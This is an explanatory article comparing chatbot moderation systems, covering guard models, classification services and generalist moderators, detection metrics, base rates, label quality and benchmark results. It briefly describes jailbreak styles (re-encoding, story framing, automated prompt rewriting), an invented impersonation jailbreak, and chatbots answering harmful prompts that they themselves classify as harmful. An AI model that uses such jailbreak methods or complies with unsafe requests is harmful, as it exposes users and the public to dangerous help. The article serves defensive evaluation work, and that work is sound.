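# Comparing moderation systems that detect and respond to unsafe content in chatbot conversations

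## What does a moderation system do in a chatbot conversation?

A moderation system reads the messages between a user and a chatbot, flags those that break a set of safety rules, and triggers a response, which may be to block an answer, have it rewritten or warn the user. The chatbot is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to carry on a conversation. The part that classifies messages as safe or unsafe is the moderator. Papers and product pages also call it a guardrail, a safeguard or a supervisor, and sometimes use the same word to cover the response as well. A moderator applies a policy, which consists of written rules and a list of harm categories such as violence, self-harm or help with crimes. Companies write their own lists, and no standard one exists.

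Researchers compare these systems on detection, which means flagging an unsafe answer when the chatbot gives one, and recovery, which means getting the conversation back to safe answers afterwards. A system can detect unsafe answers well without making the conversation safer, because the chatbot keeps giving them if nobody acts on the flags. Most published tests measure detection.

### One exchange, step by step

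A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a moderated turn works. The user's message first goes through an input check. If it passes, the chatbot writes an answer, which goes through an output check. The user receives the answer only if it passes this check too.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the input check with the question of how to buy a tiger in America. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify messages. It receives text with four parts: the policy, as numbered categories with a description of what each allows and forbids; an instruction to judge the user's messages; the conversation; and the reply format. For the tiger question, it returns "safe", and the system passes the question to the chatbot.

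Suppose the chatbot replies that the user should steal an animal from the zoo. The moderator gets the same policy, with an instruction to judge the chatbot's messages instead of the user's. It returns "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code for criminal planning. The probability the model assigns to its first word also serves as a score, and the operator can choose the threshold above which a message is flagged.

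The chatbot's answer needs its own check because a harmless question can get an unsafe answer, as in the tiger example, and a harmful question can get a safe one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a refusal and a harmful answer may follow the same prompt and need opposite labels. Chatbots that write out their reasoning before they answer add one more text to inspect. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning described ways to get a prohibited item past airport security while the final answer refused to help. In the paper's tests, the moderator receives the user's message with the reasoning, and separately the user's message with the final answer.

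The rest of the system determines what happens after a flag. OpenAI's moderation service for developers can return its scores along with a chatbot's answer, but the chatbot still generates that answer, and the developer's application controls whether it is shown. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals and not as automatic blocking decisions, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself trigger a flag. If the check fails to run, the service returns an error instead of scores, so an application needs a rule for that case.

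The intervention is whatever the system does after a flag. It can block the answer, replace it, have the chatbot generate a new one, steer the chatbot, warn the user, route the request elsewhere or end the conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, now routinely uses routing. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated checks run on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and on everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. When a request to Opus 5.5 touches certain areas of biology, the system by default reruns it on the less capable Opus 5 and tells the user. The system blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.

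### The families of moderator

Moderation systems began as classifiers that screened text on online platforms. Examples include Perspective API, which focuses on toxic language, and the early moderation services from OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues explained why these tools worked poorly for chatbots. None of them distinguished a user's messages from a chatbot's, even though users mostly ask for help and chatbots mostly provide it. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy and used a small model, which developers could access only through an API and could not retrain. Meta's alternative was Llama Guard, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) that anyone could download and adapt. It was trained and tested on a total of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses.

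Later models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have replaced the original Llama Guard, which came last of the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested on chatbots' final answers. OpenAI has also updated its moderation service. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that accepts images as well as text. The document uses Perspective API only as a baseline.

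Classification services are still the simplest moderation systems to use. An application sends a message to a company's server and gets labels back. OpenAI's service is free and covers thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI sets the categories. It also upgrades the model from time to time, so developers whose rules rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate them.

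Guard models are language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe, and many are free to download. One example is Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for messages whose safety depends on context or on whose policy applies. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test of Arabic language models, describes two versions of Qwen3Guard. The version used in the test classifies complete messages, while a streaming version gives a new verdict after every token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that reads whatever policy the developer supplies at the time of use. Older classifiers instead infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so they have to be retrained when the policy changes.

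A generalist moderator is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge messages. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this role alongside specialised moderators, using the same prompt for all the generalists.

Toolkits combine several checks with rules for what happens when one of them flags content. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the chatbot, and the developer specifies which checks run and what the chatbot should do next. One ready-made check, described in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, calls OpenAI's classification service. IBM's toolkit separates detection from response more fully. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes small detectors that run in parallel, each with one narrow job such as finding personal data, and a separate policy manager that chooses the action, such as masking a phone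 number or issuing a warning. A toolkit's detection score therefore largely measures the moderators that someone has plugged into it.

Some laboratories also run classifiers alongside their own models. Anthropic's are the best documented, and were introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic writes down what is allowed and forbidden in a document it calls a constitution, has a language model generate training examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The newer design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates whole exchanges. A classifier that takes little compute screens them first and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute. Waibl and colleagues left these classifiers out of their comparison because outside developers cannot install them in their own products. Much of the evidence about them comes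 from Anthropic.

Anthropic also uses Claude to moderate its own conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude assesses each conversation immediately after generating a response, and that the user does not see the assessment.

What these moderators take in and give back differs more than the common word "flag" suggests:

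| Moderator | Receives | Returns | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text or images | Flagged or not; a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | OpenAI |
| Llama Guard | Policy, conversation, and whose messages to judge | Safe or unsafe; codes of the violated categories | Inan and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard, complete-message version | A user message or a chatbot answer | Safe, controversial or unsafe; harm category; for answers, whether the chatbot refused | *SalamahBench* |
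| gpt-oss-safeguard | The developer's policy and the content | A verdict with the reasoning behind it | OpenAI |
| Claude's self-assessment | The conversation, just after an answer | Reason for the flag, harm category, priority, whether Claude refused | Business Today |

### Why a trained chatbot still gets a separate check

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a moderation system adds a second layer of protection for when that training fails. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and some of these work. Rebedea and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of harmful and helpful prompts. It blocked 93% of the harmful prompts by itself and close to 99% with an input and an output check added, but with the checks it also blocked 2% of the helpful requests. The checks were only prompts to a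 language model, which suggests that asking separately whether a message is harmful catches cases that the chatbot misses when it answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the gain on a current chatbot could well be smaller or larger.

A separate moderation system also makes the rules easier to change, because an operator can revise a small classifier without the work of retraining a large chatbot. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, and that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its own testing.

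DeLuca and colleagues argue more generally that safety built into a model risks being self-referential and having blind spots. A chatbot that misreads a request when answering it may misread it again when checking it. This objection applies to Claude's self-assessment and to any generalist moderator that is the same model as the chatbot. It applies less to a small classifier trained on separate data, though such a classifier can also have blind spots.

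A separate check also makes its own errors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the launch of Fable 5, the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" Fable 5 has since answered the question normally. Rebedea and colleagues recommend using their checks in addition to trained refusals and advise against relying on the checks alone.

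A chatbot's own refusal is easy to confuse with a block by a moderation classifier. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that both reach the developer's software as a "refusal", and only a further field gives the name of the classifier that fired. A tester who counts refusals without reading that field will attribute the classifier's blocks to the chatbot.

### Misalignment and recovery in four turns

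In research on moderators, "misalignment" means a chatbot response that breaks the safety policy, whatever the cause. This is narrower than its meaning in much of AI safety, where it refers to a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

A harmless invented example is a library chatbot whose policy forbids it to reveal how a novel ends. At turn 1, a reader asks what a detective story is about, and the chatbot describes the opening. At turn 2, the reader claims to be the book's editor and asks who the culprit is, and the chatbot says it was the gardener. At turn 3, the reader asks which clue gave the gardener away, and the chatbot explains. At turn 4, the reader asks what is on the last page, and the chatbot replies that it does not give endings away and suggests another book by the same author.

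The message at turn 2 is a mild jailbreak, and the answers at turns 2 and 3 are misaligned. Turn 4 is the recovery, which means the first safe response after an unsafe one. If 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe, the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 for the chatbot's answers and 0, 1, 1, 1 for the reader's messages. Together, these labels form the conversation's safety trajectory.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) provides the definitions and also records whether the user's message at the moment of recovery was safe. This matters because a safe message doesn't test the chatbot's resistance. At turn 4, the reader was still pressing for the ending, and the chatbot refused. If the reader had asked about opening hours instead, the chatbot's safe answer would still have counted as a recovery. If the chatbot gave in again at turn 5, the recovery at turn 4 would be temporary.

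A trajectory is also only as accurate as its labels. If the moderator had missed the spoiler at turn 3, the same conversation would appear to recover one turn too early. Sorokoletova and colleagues discuss a real conversation in which Llama Guard marked two of the user's messages as safe, which made the chatbot appear to respond unsafely without provocation. If those two labels were mistakes, the user was attacking from the start.

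### Detecting, observing recovery and causing it

A moderator that only detects unsafe content can be tested on fixed text, without continuing the conversation. To test how well moderators judge replies, Waibl and colleagues have each one label 1,300 pairs of a request and a reply, then compare its labels with the correct ones. Some deployed moderators also only detect. Claude's self-assessment flags conversations for later review without blocking anything, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards to intervene.

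Observing recovery requires whole conversations. Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 master's students try to jailbreak the language model Minerva-7B, and then used Llama Guard to label 597 of the resulting conversations. Neither the chatbot nor the students received these labels during the conversations, so any real recovery came from the chatbot itself or from a change in what the student asked. Errors by Llama Guard would have affected which recoveries were reported, but not whether they happened.

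To show that an intervention causes recovery, researchers would have to take conversations that have just gone wrong, continue some with the intervention and some without it, and compare how many in each group return to safe answers. A count of recoveries after flags is weak evidence without this comparison, because a chatbot may recover without the intervention.

It also has to be clear which system produced the safe answer. If the library's system had replaced the chatbot's reply at turn 2 with a stock refusal, the reader would have seen a safe message, but the chatbot would not have written a new reply and might have named the gardener when next asked. When Anthropic's system switches to a weaker model, the safe answer comes from a different chatbot. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back may trigger the same classifier again for as long as the original request remains in the conversation.

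## How is a moderator's detection scored?

Researchers score detection by comparing a moderator's verdicts on a set of items with the items' correct labels. Each verdict has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe item the moderator flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe item it misses. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a safe item it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe item it lets through. Most measures are fractions calculated from these counts, but AUROC uses the scores the moderator gives the items.

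| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Does it change with the share of unsafe items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | How much of the unsafe content does the moderator catch? | No |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How much of the safe content does it flag? | No |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | How many of its flags are right? | Yes |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − precision | How many of its flags are wrong? | Yes |
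| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | Are precision and detection rate both high? | Yes |
| AUROC | Share of all unsafe–safe pairs in which the unsafe item scores higher; ties count half | How well do the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones? | No |

The detection rate uses only unsafe items, and the false positive rate uses only safe ones. Adding safe items to a test therefore changes neither rate if the new items are about as difficult as the old ones. Precision uses both kinds of item, so it falls as safe items become more common.

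A moderator that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show whether a moderator's errors are mostly missed unsafe items or false positives. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderators on items from seven public datasets, about half of them unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma-2-9B had similar accuracy, at 85% and 83%, but GPT-4.1-mini missed 25% of the unsafe items and flagged 6% of the safe ones, while Gemma-2-9B missed under 8% and flagged 27%. An operator would choose Gemma-2-9B if missing harm worried them more than annoying users, and GPT-4.1-mini otherwise.

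F1 is the most common single score in papers on guard models, and it ignores true negatives. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using R-Judge, a test in which language models judge records of AI agents at work. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the test, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has 100% recall and 52.7% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The always-unsafe program's F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe items. It would be only 0.18 on a test with 10% unsafe items, so F1 scores from tests with different shares of unsafe items are not comparable.

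AUROC measures how often a moderator scores an unsafe message above a safe one, so calculating it doesn't require a threshold. Suppose two unsafe messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The unsafe message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An operator still has to pick a threshold, and a moderator with a high AUROC can miss many unsafe messages at the very low false positive rates that a busy service needs. AUROC also requires scores, which some services don't provide. Hu had to leave out the probability-based measures for GPT-5.4-mini because OpenAI's service hides the probabilities.

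### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are unsafe, and a moderator has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 90 of the 100 unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Its false discovery rate, the share of its 288 flags that are wrong, is about 69%. Its accuracy is 97.9%, lower than the 99% of a moderator that never flags anything.

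In general, precision equals π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate). The same moderator gives very different results as π changes:

| Share of conversations that are unsafe | Flags that are wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.08 |

Many test sets resemble the top row, but a public chatbot's traffic is probably closer to the bottom two. Overlooking this difference is the base-rate fallacy, an idea that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work.

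When unsafe conversations are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the last few unsafe conversations. If the moderator in the example caught all 100 unsafe conversations, about 66% of its flags would still be wrong. If it kept its 90% detection rate and cut its false positive rate to 0.5%, about 35% would be wrong. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, a single detector would have a precision of 57%, while a combination of several detectors would have a precision of only 13% because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

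*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a moderator on 10,654 chatbot conversations, of which 588 (5.5%) contained attacks. The moderator caught 534 attacks and raised 121 false alarms, so 18% of its flags were wrong. If only 1% of conversations contained attacks, and the moderator still caught the same share of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of other conversations, about 57% of its flags would be wrong.

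Tests often have too few safe items to measure a low false positive rate. A moderator that wrongly flags none of 300 safe items, the number in the test by Waibl and colleagues, could still have a false positive rate of up to 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 1% of conversations are unsafe, a 1% false positive rate would make about half of the moderator's flags wrong.

Operators rarely know exactly what share of their conversations is unsafe. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. It also notes that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the downsides of an intervention and the harm it prevents. A precision of 31% may be fine if a flag only sends the conversation to human review, but it is hard to defend if every flag ends the conversation.

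### How errors add up over a conversation

The figures above count one verdict per conversation, but many moderators check every message. If a moderator has a false positive rate of 2% per message and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe messages is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 9,900 safe conversations in the example would have a false alarm, instead of 198.

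Errors within one conversation are usually correlated, so this is only a guide. A user writing a crime novel may trigger false alarms repeatedly, while a user who wants recipes never triggers one. If the errors were perfectly correlated, so that a moderator flagged either all the messages in a conversation or none, the chance would stay at 2%.

*FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the calculation with experience from a deployed product. Its moderator checks messages for banned phrases and had a reported initial false positive rate of 1% per message. The independence formula predicts a false alarm in 4.9% of five-message chats, or nearly 10% if the moderator checks both sides of the conversation. In production, the rate per chat was only about 1.8 times the rate per message. Bakulin and colleagues attribute the difference to real conversations being heavily weighted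 towards safe use. The multiplier comes from one product and would be different elsewhere.

The chance of detection also grows with each unsafe answer in a conversation. If its errors were independent, a moderator that catches half of all unsafe answers would flag at least one in 87.5% of conversations that contain three. The detection rate per conversation therefore tends to be higher than the rate per answer, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

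### What counts as one item

In the library example, only the chatbot's answers at turns 2 and 3 are unsafe, but a single label for the whole conversation marks all of it unsafe. Suppose one moderator flags only the answer at turn 3, and another flags only the harmless answer at turn 1. Under that label, both get full credit. With a label for each answer, the first moderator has caught one of the two unsafe answers, while the second has missed both and raised a false alarm. Only labels for each turn can show when the chatbot's answers became unsafe and when they became safe again.

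A test that scores whole conversations also needs to include ordinary long conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a moderator flagged all 120 ordinary chats it was given when its threshold had been set with CoSafe, a multi-turn dataset whose comparison group includes many single-turn attacks.

A moderator's score also depends on whether the test scores requests or answers. Flagging turn 4 of the library example, where the chatbot refuses, is right if the test scores requests and wrong if it scores answers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a third label for whether the chatbot refused. In its example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A helpful reply and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a label for harm alone cannot distinguish them.

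Public datasets differ in whether they label the prompt, the answer, or both together. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses four of them. OpenAI's moderation set contains user prompts with no answers, Egida and BeaverTails label the answers, and Aegis 2.0 requires a joint judgment of the prompt and the answer. Hu's seven datasets even include descriptions of immoral acts and statements about social groups. An average over such datasets mixes several tasks, so a moderator can score well on average while doing poorly on answers.

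The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that datasets conflict more on requests than on answers. It attributes this to some dataset makers letting borderline requests through and trusting the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop anything risky before it reaches the chatbot. If that is right, scores for answers are more comparable than scores for requests.

### Where the correct labels come from

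Most well-known test sets rely on human annotators, who often disagree. Rao and colleagues had three people label each of 1,725 request-answer pairs and took the majority vote. They report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for whether a request was harmful, 0.50 for whether an answer was harmful and 0.72 for whether the chatbot had refused. Annotators agreed least on harm in answers, which matters most for detecting misalignment. *RSafe* (2025) reports 74% agreement among a team of 12 for Aegis, an earlier version of Aegis 2.0.

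Annotators agree more when the question is narrower. Kappa was 0.89 in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), where annotators only had to decide whether a chatbot refused or complied. It was 0.91 in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), where two annotators judged whether prompts broke Chinese compliance rules. Kappa also depends on the mix of items, so these comparisons are rough.

Even a small rate of label error can distort a test in which unsafe items are rare. Suppose annotators in the earlier example label 1% of the safe conversations as unsafe. The test then has 199 conversations labeled unsafe, of which 99 are safe. A perfect moderator would flag only the 100 that are unsafe, so its measured detection rate would be about 50%. This is a good reason to build test sets with many unsafe items and calculate precision for real traffic afterwards.

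A language model can label far more items than people can. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators on 500 items. The two agreed on 92% of items for harmful requests and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful answers. Newer models may do better. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items using each dataset's own rules, and they agreed with the existing labels with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87.

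Guard models agree with each other less than Hu's judges do. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma to judge the same answers. Each model flagged between 14% and 20% of them, but kappa between pairs of models was only 0.47 to 0.66. Much of the difference may come from policy, since Hu told the judges which rules to apply and each guard model has learned its own. A study that treats one guard model's verdicts as the truth will therefore give higher scores to moderators that resemble that model.

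The easiest method is to label items by their source. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) counted 500 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks as harmful and 500 from a collection of ordinary conversations as harmless. This labels most items correctly. But a jailbreak collection can contain a harmless request in a suspicious form, which Waibl and colleagues label as safe, and ordinary users sometimes ask for harmful things.

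Some of the errors in published scores are errors in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews a sample of its guard model's mistakes on five test sets and concludes that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. It gives examples in which flagging a prompt labelled safe looks defensible. However, the developers were judging their own model, and they checked only cases where it disagreed with the label. Such a check can only make the model look better, because it misses cases where the label and the model's verdict are both wrong. An independent relabelling of the whole test set would be fairer.

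Mistakes in handling labels can also affect scores. In *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, fixing a bug in how one dataset's labels were loaded raised F1 on data from outside the training distribution by 4.6 percentage points. Trying many different training settings had changed it by only 0.4 points.

### What makes a comparison unfair

A moderator has an advantage when the test resembles its training data. Rao and colleagues drew WildGuardTest from the same pool of synthetic prompts and answers that they used to train WildGuard, so the items are different but the style and rules are the same. They also tested on ten other public benchmarks, which reduces the problem for their own paper but not for a reader who compares WildGuard with other models on WildGuardTest alone. Conversely, *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained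 on other collections of harmful content did poorly on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot.

The more serious case is contamination, in which the training data included test items or near copies of them. Young compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects contamination, and a 57-point drop makes that plausible. But the new prompts also differed in kind. Many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may have made them harder. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts of the same kind as the public ones. A small drop also doesn't prove that a moderator is good, since one that does poorly on public prompts has less accuracy to lose.

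Researchers who have a moderator's training data can check directly whether it overlaps with the test data. *COGNIT-Guard* searched for identical texts, and found and removed 28 rule-breaking prompts that appeared in both the training and test files. This method misses paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026) instead measured how similar in meaning each test item was to the closest training item. On a scale where 1 means identical, at least 99.7% of the test instructions scored below 0.90. Outsiders usually can't run these checks because they don't have the training data. Only three of the eleven moderators that Rao and colleagues listed in 2024 had public training data.

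Synthetic test text can carry traces of the model that generated it. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, a modified model from the French company Mistral wrote the synthetic items. In the first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful items, far ahead of the rest. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase the synthetic items, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, and no other moderator's score changed much. The advantage was only a few points, but the gaps between leading moderators in such tests are often just as small.

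Some public jailbreak collections come from programs that rewrite a prompt until a particular chatbot complies. These prompts can contain odd strings of text that a moderator learns to recognise, and its score is then a poor guide to how well it detects attacks on other chatbots. Test sets of answers also become outdated. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B and the prompts in ToxicChat from users of Vicuna. Both chatbots date from 2023, and a current chatbot's unsafe answers may be longer and less obviously unsafe.

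Vendors also choose how to present tests of their own products. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) argued in *BELLS* that third parties should evaluate moderators because in-house figures are not a solid basis for comparison. The Qwen3Guard report shows how much a reporting choice can affect a comparison. Qwen3Guard can treat its "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and a note under the results states that the averages use whichever mode scored better on each test set. On English requests, this gives the largest version an average F1 of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, a rival. Using one mode throughout would lower the average to 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), behind PolyGuard. The choice makes little difference on English answers, where the reported average is 83.9, strict mode alone gives 83.6, and the best rival scores 79.9.

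## Which kinds of moderator detect unsafe content best?

The best guard models and the best generalist moderators detect about the same share of plainly harmful content. Generalists do better on jailbreaks than the products built to catch them, mainly because generalists flag far fewer harmless prompts. The evidence comes from a handful of comparisons, few of them large, between generalists and specialised moderators. Specialised moderators are systems built for moderation, including guard models, classification services such as OpenAI's, and detectors that look only for jailbreaks or similar attacks.

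GuardBench, from 2024, was the first public comparison by outsiders. It combined 40 safety datasets and mainly covered Llama Guard, IBM's Granite models and related models. It predates today's moderators, so it is now of historical interest. Waibl and colleagues also mention the AI Guardrails Index, which ranks 24 systems, but its publisher sells moderators and ranks its own products first in most categories.

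### The 2025 test that favoured generalists

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five moderation products on the market with six general-purpose models. The test used 990 direct prompts, sorted into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Some of the jailbreaks changed the encoding or spelling of a request, some wrapped it in a story, and some came from a program that rewrites a prompt repeatedly. The general-purpose models were briefly instructed to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Every item was a single user message, so the test didn't cover unsafe answers.

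All six general-purpose models ranked above all five moderation products on the researchers' combined score. GPT-4 came first with 0.926. Mistral Large, the lowest-ranked general-purpose model, scored 0.825, only slightly above the highest-ranked product, NeMo Guardrails, at 0.820. NeMo Guardrails also relied on a general-purpose model, sending each prompt to GPT-3.5 with elaborate instructions.

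Two column labels in the published results appear to be swapped. The "adversarial" detection rates for Lakera Guard (66.5%) and LangKit (23.6%) almost exactly match the averages of the paper's separate results for direct prompts (66.5% and 23.4%). Mariaccia and colleagues also write that some products missed nearly all direct harmful questions, which fits the results only if the labels are swapped. The table below corrects them.

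| Moderator | Type | Direct harmful prompts detected | Jailbreaks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Generalist | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | Generalist | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generalist | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generalist | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Generalist | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | Generalist | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
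| NeMo Guardrails | Product using GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | Product | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

The result is less one-sided than the ranking makes it look, because three of the products caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large did. The products fell behind mostly on direct questions, where LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught almost nothing. Waibl and colleagues class both as jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors, and a plainly worded harmful question contains none of the patterns that such detectors look for.

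The near-zero false positive rates of these two products are also misleading. Mariaccia and colleagues report that both flagged many harmless prompts, especially those in jailbreak form, so the published rates probably cover only direct prompts.

The same study found that models often answer questions they correctly classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the harmful prompts it had correctly classified in a separate test, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This supports using a separate moderation check, even when the moderator and the chatbot are the same model. It also makes a model's detection rate a poor predictor of how safely it behaves as a chatbot.

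### The 2026 test of requests and answers

Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells moderators, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. They scored the systems separately on requests, answers, jailbreaks and prompt injection. 24 moderators labelled 1,400 requests, 300 of them harmless, and 23 moderators labelled 1,300 request-answer pairs. The harmful items covered eleven categories for requests and ten for answers. The researchers ran both tests five times.

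The leaders and some well-known systems scored as follows:

| Moderator | Type | Unsafe answers detected | False positive rate, answers | Harmful requests detected | False positive rate, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | Generalist | 96.1% | 6.9% | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict mode) | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 95.4% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 0.3% |
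| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 94.6% | 0.2% | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| WildGuard | Specialised | 91.3% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generalist | 91.3% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 82.3% | 2.7% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 69.9% | 0.7% | 74.1% | 2.3% |
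| ShieldGemma-2B | Specialised | 18.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The best specialised moderators and the best generalists both detect about 93% to 96% of unsafe content. On answers, the first five moderators in the table are statistically tied in detection. On requests, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B are tied for the lead. The two types also have similar median detection rates, calculated from the full results. On answers, the median is about 91% for specialised moderators and 92% for generalists, and on requests it is 89.0% for specialised moderators and 89.5% for generalists.

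The specialised moderators were about five times faster, comparing the median of each type.

Specialised moderators scored between 18% and 96% on answers, while generalists scored between 79% and 96%. A buyer therefore learns little from the type alone, though a bad choice can be much worse among specialised moderators.

The tied leaders differ in their false positive rates. If 1% of answers were unsafe and the measured rates held, about 88% of Ministral 3B's flags would be wrong. Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 300 harmless pairs, though that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of around 1%.

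A moderator's score on requests doesn't predict its score on answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 65% of harmful requests and 92% of unsafe answers, possibly because the user's intention can be unclear from a request but not from an answer that contains harmful instructions. Only the scores on answers matter for detecting misalignment.

Some moderators also miss most of the unsafe content in particular categories. OpenAI's service caught 32% of answers involving harmful manipulation, such as scams, compared with 70% of unsafe answers overall. Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of answers involving academic cheating, spam and similar misconduct. An overall score doesn't show these weaknesses, so an operator mainly worried about fraud would want the scores for the category that covers it.

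Real traffic would be harder than this test, because Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of the request set, and most of the answer set corresponds to the same requests. Leaving it out helps Qwen3Guard's strict mode in particular. On answers, the model's detection rate would fall from 95.8% in strict mode to 88.8% in loose mode. Strict mode had no downside in this test, but it could produce many false alarms in conversations about medicine, crime fiction or politics.

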